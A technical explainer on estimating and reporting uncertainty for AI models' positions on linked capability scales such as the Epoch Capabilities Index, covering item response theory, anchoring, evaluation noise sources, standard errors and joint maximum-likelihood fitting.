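# Estimating and reporting uncertainty for AI models' positions on linked capability scales

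## How benchmarks are linked into one scale, and which results need an interval

A linked capability scale puts AI models on one numerical axis even when they were tested on different benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or science questions, on which a model is scored between 0 and 1, usually by the share of tasks it gets right. The best-known linked scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI has published since 2025. A model's position on the ECI is a single number, estimated from its scores on the few benchmarks that somebody happened to run and from estimates of how hard those benchmarks are. Anyone who wants to say that one model beats another, or that progress has sped up, needs to know how far off that number could be.

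Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They start from the problem that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Two strong recent models would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, and two early models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In neither case would the scores show which model is more capable. Plain averages would not solve this, because they would favour models that took only easy tests.

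### A model that took two benchmarks

Take four models and three mathematics benchmarks from an early edition of the index. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME of problems in the style of an American olympiad qualifier, and FrontierMath of problems that reach up to research level. Epoch AI lists these scores for them ("high" is a setting for how long the model reasons, and a dash marks an empty cell):

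| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.07 | – |
| o3-mini (high) | – | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 0.91 | 0.27 |

Such a table is called a score matrix. Llama 2-70B (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) have no benchmark in common, so comparing their average scores, 0.70 and 0.59, would wrongly rank Llama 2-70B higher.

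GPT-4o mini links GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME because it was tested on both, scoring 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS. Since the same model took both tests, OTIS must be much harder. GPT-4o mini also scored higher than Llama 2-70B on GSM8K and far lower than GPT-5 on OTIS. This ranks Llama 2-70B below GPT-5, with GPT-4o mini between them, even though Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls this method stitching, in which the index infers the relative difficulty of benchmarks from models tested on several of them.

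### The linking formula

Ordering the models is easy enough. To say how far apart they stand, one needs a rule that connects positions with scores, and the ECI uses a logistic curve:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here the score is the expected score of model m on benchmark b, and actual scores scatter around it. C_m is the model's position, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The benchmark slope, α_b, sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. The exponential function, exp, makes the expected score follow an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

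The formula comes from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, was developed in educational testing to compare students who had taken different exams. Educational testers apply it to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmark scores because question-level answers are not available for many benchmarks. They use a single number for each model for simplicity, though they concede that it cannot fully capture what a model can do. Claude models, for instance, score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on a visual one.

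Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can differ in how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (the distance is 2.77 divided by the slope). ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply near its difficulty, but soon stops separating them further away, where scores are all close to 0% or 100%.

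We can rearrange the formula to calculate the distances between models in the small matrix: ln(s / (1 − s)) = α_b (C_m − D_b), where s is the score. If we assume for now that all three benchmarks have a slope of 1, the GSM8K scores put GPT-4o mini about 1.5 units above Llama 2-70B. The OTIS scores put o3-mini 3.8 units above GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 another 1.1 above o3-mini. The FrontierMath scores independently give the same 1.1 units between o3-mini and GPT-5. Adding the three steps puts GPT-5 6.4 units above Llama 2-70B.

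The seven scores do not determine the scale as well as they appear to. Two models took both OTIS and FrontierMath, so their scores give some information about how those benchmarks' slopes compare. Only GPT-4o mini links GSM8K to the other benchmarks, and one shared model is not enough to tell whether GSM8K's slope is steep or shallow. If that slope were 0.5, the step from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4o mini would be 2.9 units and the whole distance 7.8, and the seven scores would fit just as well. Four positions, three difficulties and three slopes make ten unknowns. Convention fixes two of these, as explained below, which leaves eight to estimate from seven scores.

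Epoch AI's full fit from that time used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. It places Llama 2-70B at 116.8, GPT-4o mini at 126.1, o3-mini at 140.5 and GPT-5 at 149.6. The order is the same as in our chain, but the spacing changes once the fit includes other benchmarks and estimated slopes. The step from o3-mini to GPT-5 is now almost as long as the step from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4o mini.

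Some of the result depends on choices made before fitting. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch rescales each multiple-choice benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0, and each benchmark with known errors so that the best attainable score counts as 1. It also takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. The original FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems. Rescaling the matrix above for those errors raises o3-mini's score from 0.11 to 0.19 and GPT-5's from 0.27 to 0.47. The distance between the two models on the scale, as measured by FrontierMath, grows from 1.1 units to 1.3.

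### Why the scale needs anchors

Scores cannot determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, however many we collect. Positions and difficulties enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 10 to all of them leaves every expected score unchanged. Halving every position and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. For example, a model at 150 has 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368 on WeirdML, which gives the 59% above. On the halved scale, it has 0.16 × (75 − 72.7) = 0.368, which gives the same expected score.

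The builder of a scale must fix two values by convention, and the models or benchmarks given these values are called anchors. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two scales relate roughly as Celsius does to Fahrenheit. On the WinoGrande scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 ECI points, or about 24 points per unit. GPT-4, at 1.60, then converts to 125.0. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it at 125.8, based on a later fit with different data.

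An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' ECIs, as Epoch AI says. Epoch adds that it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive. Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, a model's ECI can also move a little when other models get new benchmark results, even if its own results stay the same. The anchor models have no interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, so the choice of anchors affects how wide the intervals look.

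### How thin the data are

After dropping every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is an average of 7.4 scores per model, and about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full matrix. From these they estimate 253 parameters, with about five scores for each: a position for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus the two values that the anchor fixes.

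Some scores locate a model less precisely than others. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most scores on them fall on the flat lower end of the curve, where models at very different positions get nearly the same score. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty are too high for this reason. Epoch AI has since tightened its entry rule and now admits a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9.

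By Epoch AI's count, the matrix had grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models with a reported position by September 2026. This growth does not necessarily mean that any one model is better measured. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits a larger benchmark set, treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker and adds groups of humans. Only 6% of the cells in its matrix are filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The share of filled cells is far lower than in the 2025 data, but the number of scores per test-taker, which is what matters for a single position, is only slightly lower.

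### Four results, four intervals

People draw several kinds of conclusion from a linked scale, and an interval for one kind does not serve for another.

The most basic result is a model's position on the scale. In its data on models up to December 2025, Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Llama 2-70B is at 113.6, with an interval from 96.2 to 117.4. The older model's interval is three times as wide, and most of it lies below the estimate, so a single "plus or minus" figure would misdescribe it.

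Readers more often care about the gap between two models, which needs its own interval. In the same table, GPT-5.2 is at 152.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The two models' intervals overlap over most of their length. But both positions depend on the same estimated benchmark difficulties and so share part of their error, which means the overlap alone doesn't show that the gap could be zero.

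News coverage tends to focus on rank. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with an ECI of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. That lead is small compared with the intervals of the leading models six months earlier, which were often five to eight points wide. A model's rank also depends on the scores of all its close rivals, so the data may show that it belongs in the top five without showing whether it is first or fourth.

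The trend slope, the change in capability per year, also needs an interval. Ho and colleagues fit a line to the frontier models, those that set a new record on release, and find a rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. Claiming that progress has accelerated means comparing two such slopes, each with its own error and based on fewer models than the whole series.

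### Standard error, confidence interval and credible interval

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it would probably get a slightly different score, such as 66 or 73. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over many such repetitions, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the average. If the model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 0.046 here, or 4.6 percentage points.

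What this amounts to on the capability scale depends on the benchmark. To convert it, one divides by the steepness of the curve at that point, α_b × s(1 − s). With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the 4.6 percentage points become 1.0 ECI point; with WeirdML's 0.08 they become 2.7. Now let the model get 97 of 100 right on the steeper benchmark. The standard error of the score shrinks to 1.7 percentage points, but that of the position grows to 2.8 ECI points, because the curve is nearly flat up there. (All this treats difficulty and slope as known, which they never are, so the real errors are larger.)

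A confidence interval turns an estimate and its standard error into a range. In the simplest case, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 0.61 to 0.79 for the score of 0.70. If we drew many sets of questions and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. This does not imply a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.61 and 0.79. A 90% interval uses 1.645 standard errors and is about a sixth narrower, so the widths of Epoch's 90% ranges are not directly comparable with the width of the 95% range for the trend slope above.

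A 90% credible interval can be read as having a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the prior and the assumptions about noise. The prior is a distribution over the values that seem possible before the scores come in. The analyst combines it with the scores to get a posterior distribution, and the interval holds 90% of the posterior probability. If the prior or the noise assumptions are poor, the interval will be unreliable. Epoch AI now reports each ECI position as the posterior mean, with a credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

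Both kinds of interval, as the ECI uses them, are for an underlying quantity, not the next score a model will get. When Epoch AI plotted the expected benchmark score at each ECI value with a 90% confidence band, it warned that individual models may fall outside the band. A range for a single new score is a prediction interval, which is wider because it also accounts for the model's particular strengths and weaknesses and for noise in the test.

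## Deciding which sources of error the interval should cover

An interval describes how far a result would move if the measurement had been done differently, so the analyst must first decide which differences to consider. Suppose a model has scores on eight benchmarks. Epoch could run the same eight again, with the same questions, and get slightly different scores. The benchmarks' developers could write new questions of the same kind. Someone could also choose eight other benchmarks. Each of these changes introduces more error than the one before and requires a wider interval.

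### Are the benchmarks fixed or a sample?

Educational testers describe this choice using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The analyst lists whatever could vary in a test, such as the questions, the graders or the day, and treats each as either fixed or random. If questions are fixed, the conclusions need only hold for the questions in the data, whereas if they are random, those questions are treated as a sample and the conclusions should hold for others like them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, treats benchmarks as random because it aimed to test whether a model would keep its position on other benchmarks.

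There is a good case for treating the ECI's 59 benchmarks as fixed. Nobody drew them at random, and it is hard to say what population they would be a sample of, since Epoch AI's list includes an old and a new version of FrontierMath and both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. An interval for fixed benchmarks can be calculated without defining a population, and anyone with the budget can check it by rerunning the tests. It is also the right interval for some questions, such as whether GPT-5.5 Pro would still trail Claude Fable 5 if Epoch repeated the same tests.

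Most readers of the index, though, take a model's position as a sign of how it will do on untested work. The set of benchmarks also keeps growing, so next year's positions will depend partly on benchmarks that do not exist yet. For claims about general capability, or about progress over several years, the interval should therefore treat the benchmarks as a sample. Even then, it only extends to benchmarks that resemble the ones in the set. Ho and colleagues concede that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and resampling cannot show how models would do on kinds of work missing from the data.

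The two answers often give similar intervals, because most models have been run on only a small part of the fixed set. Suppose a model was run on 8 of the 59 benchmarks and we want the position it would have on all 59. For a sample of n from a finite population of N, survey statisticians multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), which is √(1 − 8/59) = 0.93 here, so the interval for the whole fixed set is only 7% narrower than the interval for an unlimited supply of similar benchmarks. (This assumes the eight are a random sample of the 59, which is optimistic because new models are mostly run on new benchmarks.) To get a much narrower interval, we would have to treat the eight benchmarks this model was run on as the fixed set. But other models were run on other benchmarks, and the purpose of linking is to put all the models on one scale.

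### Questions and runs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of the AI developer Anthropic, is the usual starting point for error bars on a single benchmark. The paper treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. Under this assumption, the earlier formula for the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), applies. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

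That formula assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks have questions that are not independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

Language models also give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. Miller splits the variance of a score accordingly:

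Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's average score on a question over many attempts, and σ² is the variance of its attempts at that question. Var(x) measures how unevenly the model does across questions, and E[σ²] measures how much its answers vary from run to run. Averaging K attempts per question divides the second term by K but does not change the first. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two terms 1/12 and 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

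On a real programming benchmark, repetition helped less. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions, which repetition cannot reduce. Endless reruns would therefore remove 5% to 41% of the variance, and 3% to 23% of the standard error.

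Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the opposite when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. Variation between repeated answers usually outweighed variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 6 points if one ignored that both had taken the same test. Comparing them question by question reduced it to 4, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to 1 or 2.

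These findings are compatible. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when we subtract one score from the other. That error remains in full in a single model's score. Epoch AI's own GPQA results fit this. It ran one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times and reports a mean of 0.55 with an error of 0.03. If the 3,168 answers had come from as many independent questions, the error would have been below 0.01.

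One answer per question is not enough to measure the two parts separately, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs. This matters little for the total, because √(s(1 − s)/n) already covers both parts when each question gets one answer. The same study deals with benchmarks on which another language model grades the answers, which adds a further source of error. If the grader consistently favours some systems, adding questions will not average out this bias.

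### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Scores also depend on the test setup. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that differences in setup, from the wording of the prompt to the company that hosts the model, make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. On agentic benchmarks, where the model works through a long task, the largest differences come from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds it the results. The Decoder's news report on Epoch's tests puts the effect at up to 15 percentage points for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. GLM-4.6, a public-weights model hosted by many companies, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others.

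Ordinary settings matter less, but still more than the number of questions. Popular software packages for running benchmarks differ in their prompts and in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. One model scored from 74% to 80% under such configurations, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet case above, the developer claimed 65% and Epoch measured 55%, a gap of about three of Epoch's standard errors, which Epoch attributes to evaluation settings. However, in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), three families of prompts contributed little variance compared with the other sources.

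It is unclear whether an interval can cover the effects of phrasing, temperature and context. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, doubt that it makes sense to treat them as random noise. Theories of human testing assume that errors average out to zero, whereas changing the phrasing, temperature or context can shift a model's performance systematically. Benchmark makers choose many questions but usually give each a single phrasing, so the effect of rephrasing cannot be estimated from the data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, would include errors from questions, prompt variants and repeated runs in the interval, because they shrink when averaged over more questions, variants and runs. The effects of temperature and scoring method do not shrink this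 way, and Messing would rather see the result reported under each setting.

On a linked scale, differences in setup between models cause errors in the positions of particular models. If every model took a test with the same poor scaffold, the test would look harder, and most of the error would go into its estimated difficulty. But the external results in Epoch's data, as Ho and colleagues note, generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. Developers also change their methods from one release to the next. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI took the majority vote of 64 answers on AIME, a mathematics contest, for its model o1 and of only 8 for o3. A scale that uses developers' own figures inherits these differences.

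### A model's particular strengths and weaknesses

Scores would still deviate from the fitted curve even with unlimited questions, unlimited runs and the same scaffold for every model, because a single position cannot fully describe a model. When Ho and colleagues cross-validated their fit by predicting held-out scores, the mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. Epoch AI now estimates this noise separately for each benchmark, starting from a prior centred on the same value, 0.10.

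The 10 points include every source of error discussed so far. On a test of GPQA's size, the error from questions and runs has a variance of only 0.036² = 0.0013 at a score of 50%, about an eighth of the total. Setup and specialisation must account for most of the rest, but a table of scores alone cannot separate them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* could separate them because it ran every model on each benchmark with each scaffold. It found that differences in how particular models did on particular benchmarks made up 58.8% of the random variance. This split is rough because the analysis rests on five models and four safety benchmarks. When *Safety Under Scaffolding* varied the data slightly, the intervals for the reliability of the models' ordering, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0 and ended between 0.75 and 0.89.

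Whether a model's unusual strength in one area, such as coding, counts as a source of error depends on whether the benchmarks are treated as fixed or as a sample. If they are fixed and every model takes all of them, the strength is part of the result, but if they are a sample, a model that is good at coding and happened to take many coding tests will score too high by chance. Epoch's fit in effect takes the second view, because it treats every departure from the curve as random noise. Its intervals therefore already include some of the error from which benchmarks a model happened to take, even though the fit never resamples them.

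### From score error to scale error

Dividing an error in a score by the steepness of the curve, α·s(1 − s), converts it to an error in position. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a score of 50%, the steepness is 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0525, so one ECI point corresponds to 5.25 percentage points of score. The table uses ARC-AGI's slope for all the errors above to make them comparable, although each benchmark has its own slope.

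| Source of error | Size in the score | ECI points at slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 198 questions, one run, score of 50% | standard error of 3.6 points | 0.7 |
| Prompt and temperature settings | range from 74% to 80% | 1.6 |
| Scaffold, scores around 50% | range of 15 points | 2.9 |
| Hosting company | range from 80% to 40% | 8.5 |
| All departures from the curve, score of 50% | standard deviation of 10 points | 1.9 |

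The table uses the exact curve at both ends of the wide ranges. The ranges are differences between extremes, so they should not be compared directly with the standard errors. Still, an interval based only on the number of questions would be less than half as wide as one based on the full scatter around the curve. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the same 10 points of scatter correspond to 5 ECI points.

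### How much one benchmark contributes

Scores scatter less near 0% and 100% than in the middle, since there is less room. Epoch therefore gives a score with expected value s a standard deviation of 2σ√(s(1 − s)), where σ is the benchmark's noise at 50%. Dividing by the steepness gives the standard error of the position from one benchmark:

SE = 2σ / (α√(s(1 − s)))

Statisticians call 1/SE² the information in a measurement. For one benchmark it is

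information = α² s(1 − s) / (4σ²)

With α = 0.21, σ = 0.10 and s = 0.5, the information is 0.276 and the standard error is 1.9 ECI points, as in the table. At s = 0.95, the information falls to 0.052 and the standard error rises to 4.4 ECI points, even though the scatter in the score falls to 4.4 percentage points.

A symmetric "plus or minus 4.4" also misdescribes the uncertainty at a score of 95%, because a score one standard deviation lower moves the model's position down 3.2 points, while a score one standard deviation higher moves it up 10 points.

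The noise assumption matters a lot at the ends of the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does the same conversion for FrontierMath Tier 4. It assumes constant noise and gets ±0.75 ECI points at a score of 50% and ±4 at 95%. But real scores scatter less at the ends, according to the post. If we let the noise shrink there as Epoch does, the uncertainty at 95% is only ±1.7.

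If both benchmarks have the same σ, ARC-AGI contributes almost seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model near their shared difficulty, because the formula squares the benchmark slope. WeirdML contributes more once a model is more than about 18 points from that difficulty.

When the errors on different benchmarks are independent, the total information is the sum of the information from each benchmark. Eight benchmarks like the first example give a total of 8 × 0.276 = 2.2, for a standard error of 0.67 points and a 90% interval about 2.2 points wide. The leading models' published intervals are much wider, partly because real models rarely score near 50% on every benchmark and because Epoch has to estimate difficulties and slopes along with the positions.

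### Errors that several benchmarks share

The figure of 0.67 is also too optimistic because a model that scores above the curve on one coding benchmark will probably do so on the next. Ho and colleagues found such patterns by developer. Gemini models, unlike several Claude models, did better than predicted on GeoBench, a visual test. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* provides further evidence. Its four-axis index predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version did, and the extra skill axes would not have helped if departures from a single scale were independent. Some of that gain may come from the human test-takers in its data, who are good at puzzles that are hard for models.

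A shared setup can have the same effect. If one badly configured host serves a model on six benchmarks, all six scores will be too low. Related tests make the problem worse, and the ECI's fit includes several, such as the old and new FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight in their fit, even though the split adds no new answers.

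*HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), describes evaluation data as nested: repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains such as coding or reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues warn that analyses that ignore this nesting lead to overconfident conclusions.

Positive correlation between the benchmarks' errors limits how much averaging reduces the standard error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over n benchmarks is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance from a single one. For example, if ρ = 0.3, the standard error from our eight benchmarks rises from 0.67 to 1.2 points, which is what fewer than three independent benchmarks would give. Adding more benchmarks with the same correlation would never reduce it below about 1.0.

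## Fitting by joint maximum likelihood or least squares

The standard errors in the previous section assume that each benchmark's difficulty and slope are known. In practice, analysts must estimate these from the same scores they use to estimate the models' positions. Joint maximum likelihood estimates them all together. It treats every position, difficulty and slope as a fixed unknown and searches for the combination that makes the observed scores most probable. Least squares, which Ho and colleagues used, is a special case.

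### The fitting procedure

For any proposed set of values, the logistic formula gives an expected score for each filled cell of the score matrix. The difference between the actual and the expected score is the residual, and the loss is the sum of the squared residuals:

loss = Σ (score(m, b) − 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b))))²

The sum excludes empty cells. Ho and colleagues add an L2 penalty with a strength of 0.1. In its usual form, this would be 0.1 times the sum of the squared parameters, which pulls the estimates toward zero.

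The fit starts with every position and difficulty at 0 and every benchmark slope at 1, so the expected score is 50% in every cell. The Trust Region Reflective algorithm from SciPy, a Python library, then improves the fit in steps. At each step, it replaces the curves with straight lines around the current values and solves that easier problem, but it limits how far the values can move because the lines are only accurate nearby. If the loss falls about as much as the lines predict, the next step may be longer. Otherwise, the algorithm shortens the step and tries again. The first step moves positions and difficulties, but the scores give it no information about slopes, because changing a slope at the starting values leaves every expected score at 50%. The whole fit takes a few seconds.

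Ho and colleagues anchor the scale with WinoGrande's slope and difficulty, but they fix only the slope during the fit. Afterwards, they shift all positions and difficulties so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0. If the penalty applies equally to positions and difficulties, it therefore pulls them towards their common average, not towards WinoGrande's difficulty.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, study a simpler case, the Rasch model, which uses the same curve for single right-or-wrong questions and gives them all the same slope. They apply it to college admission tests that share some questions, and to US Senate votes to compare senators who never served together. For this model, the function to minimise is convex (bowl-shaped), so when a solution exists, any starting values lead to the same answer. Estimating the slopes as well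 removes this guarantee, so an analyst should check that different starting values give the same fit.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the Rasch model's parameters are determined only if the filled cells connect all the test-takers and questions in one chain. With the ECI's formula, such a chain can still leave a slope undetermined, as it did for GSM8K in the first section.

### When least squares is maximum likelihood

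Suppose every score equals its expected value plus a normally distributed error, and that the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood of n scores is then

log L = −n ln(σ√(2π)) − loss / (2σ²)

where the loss leaves out the penalty. Positions, difficulties and slopes enter only through the loss, so whatever values minimise the loss also maximise the likelihood.

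Real scores fit this assumption only roughly. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no evidence that Ho and colleagues' residuals departed from normality (p ≈ 0.81), but three other tests rejected normality. The assumption of equal scatter is probably the bigger problem, because scatter shrinks towards the ends of the curve (from 10 points to 4.4 in the previous section's example). With weights proportional to 1/σ², a score near 95% should then count about five times as much as one near 50%, but ordinary least squares counts them equally.

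### Standard errors from the curvature of the loss

The loss is lowest at the fitted values. If it rises steeply when we move a parameter away from its fitted value, the data determine that parameter well.

Take a single position C, with every difficulty and slope known. Moving C by a small distance d changes the expected score on benchmark b by α_b s_b(1 − s_b)d, where s_b is the expected score. The loss rises by about d² times the sum of [α_b s_b(1 − s_b)]² over the model's benchmarks. The same sum gives the standard error:

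SE = σ / √(Σ [α_b s_b(1 − s_b)]²)

For eight benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope, expected scores of 50% and a σ of 0.10, the SE is 0.67 ECI points, as before. Substituting the SE for d shows that moving a position by one SE raises the loss by σ². Moving it by 1.96 SEs, to the edge of a 95% interval, raises the loss by 1.96²σ² = 3.84σ².

With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix, the Hessian, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its off-diagonal entries show how far a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another. Inverting the Hessian and multiplying by 2σ² gives the variances of the parameters and the covariances between them.

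### Holding the other parameters fixed

One can trace out the profile likelihood for a model's position by fixing the position at each of a range of values, re-optimising all the other parameters each time, and recording the lowest loss. The 95% interval contains every position at which this loss is within 3.84σ² of the minimum. This interval is at least as wide as one computed with the other parameters held at their fitted values, because re-optimising can only lower the loss.

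The four-model matrix from the first section shows how large the difference can be. We again assume that all slopes are 1, and we fix Llama 2-70B as the anchor. We also assume that each score, after conversion to ln(s / (1 − s)), has an independent standard error of 0.4, equivalent to 10 percentage points at a score of 50%. If we hold everything else fixed, GPT-5's position depends only on its own two scores, so its standard error is 0.4/√2 = 0.28 units.

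But GPT-4o mini is the only link between Llama 2-70B and the difficulties of OTIS and FrontierMath. The step from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4o mini uses two GSM8K scores and contributes a variance of 2 × 0.4². GPT-4o mini's OTIS score adds 0.4². The scores of o3-mini and GPT-5 add 0.75 × 0.4², which is less than the 0.4² from a single score because FrontierMath provides a second connection between GPT-5 and OTIS. The total variance is 3.75 × 0.4² = 0.60, so the standard error is 0.77 units. The interval from a full re-optimisation is therefore 2.7 times as wide as the one that holds the other parameters fixed.

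The difference is smaller when the matrix is denser. If m other models with known positions also took each of a model's benchmarks, re-estimating the difficulties would widen the model's interval by a factor of √(1 + 1/m). The interval would be 12% wider for m = 4 and under 2% wider for m = 34, which is about the average in the data of Ho and colleagues. In the large-sample theory of Chen and colleagues, the standard error of a test-taker's position approaches its value with all difficulties known.

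That limit is too optimistic for data like the ECI's. The other models' positions and the slopes are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues also measure positions relative to the average test-taker, whereas Ho and colleagues measure them relative to WinoGrande, an old benchmark far from the newest models. Epoch AI finds that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the ECI's current fit. If the estimates of two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, holding one fixed shrinks the standard error of the other to √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 of its proper value.

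Profile intervals can also reflect the lopsided uncertainty near the ends of the curve, which intervals based on curvature alone cannot. Suppose a model's only score is 95%, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a constant σ of 0.10. The curvature gives a standard error of 10 ECI points, and so a symmetric interval of about 20 points either way. The profile interval ends where the loss has risen by 3.84σ², which happens when the expected score drops to 75%, 8.7 ECI points below the estimate. The interval has no upper end, because even an expected score of 100% is only 5 percentage points from the observed score, too few to raise the loss by that much.

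### The many-parameters problem

More data usually improves estimates, but in a joint fit each additional model adds an unknown position as well as scores. Neyman and Scott (1948) showed that maximum likelihood can then converge to a wrong value, however much data is added. In their setting, as *RKL* (2017) defines it, there are N groups of J measurements. Each group has its own mean, all groups share one variance, σ², and N grows while J stays fixed.

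Suppose J is 2 and one pair of measurements is 68 and 72. The estimated mean is 70, and both measurements are 2 away from it. If the true mean were 67 or 74, the measurements would be further from it on average. Because each mean is estimated from its own pair, the deviations from it are too small, and the maximum likelihood estimate of σ² converges to half the true value. In general, it converges to (J − 1)/J of the true value.

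*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) objects to blaming maximum likelihood for this. With two measurements per group, the variance of each estimated mean stays at σ²/2 however many groups are added, so the setting itself makes the means impossible to estimate well. A model's position on a linked scale is a group-level unknown like these means. Another statistical method could correct the estimate of σ², but the position of a model with four scores would still be estimated from only those four scores.

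The same problem can distort difficulty estimates. Andersen (1973) examined the Rasch model with only two questions. Suppose question 2 is 1 unit harder than question 1 and a very large number of people answer both. Those who get both right or both wrong provide no information about the gap. Among those who get exactly one right, the odds that it was question 1 are e¹, or about 2.72 to 1, so about 73% of them get question 1 right.

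Joint maximum likelihood must also estimate a position for each of these people. For someone with one right answer out of two, the best-fitting position is halfway between the two difficulties, so the estimated odds of getting question 1 right are exp(gap/2). To match the observed odds of 2.72 to 1, half the gap must equal 1. The estimated gap is therefore 2, twice the true value, and adding more people does not correct it.

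### What it does to the Rosetta Stone fit

The problem is less severe for benchmark scores than for Andersen's single answers. A score with 10 points of scatter at 50% is as informative as 25 right-or-wrong answers, since √(0.25/25) = 0.10, and the models in Ho and colleagues' data have 7.4 scores on average. Where the curve is nearly straight, subtracting a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another also cancels out the model's position, so errors in positions do not stretch the gaps between difficulties much. The main problem there is that the fit underestimates the noise, as Neyman and Scott described.

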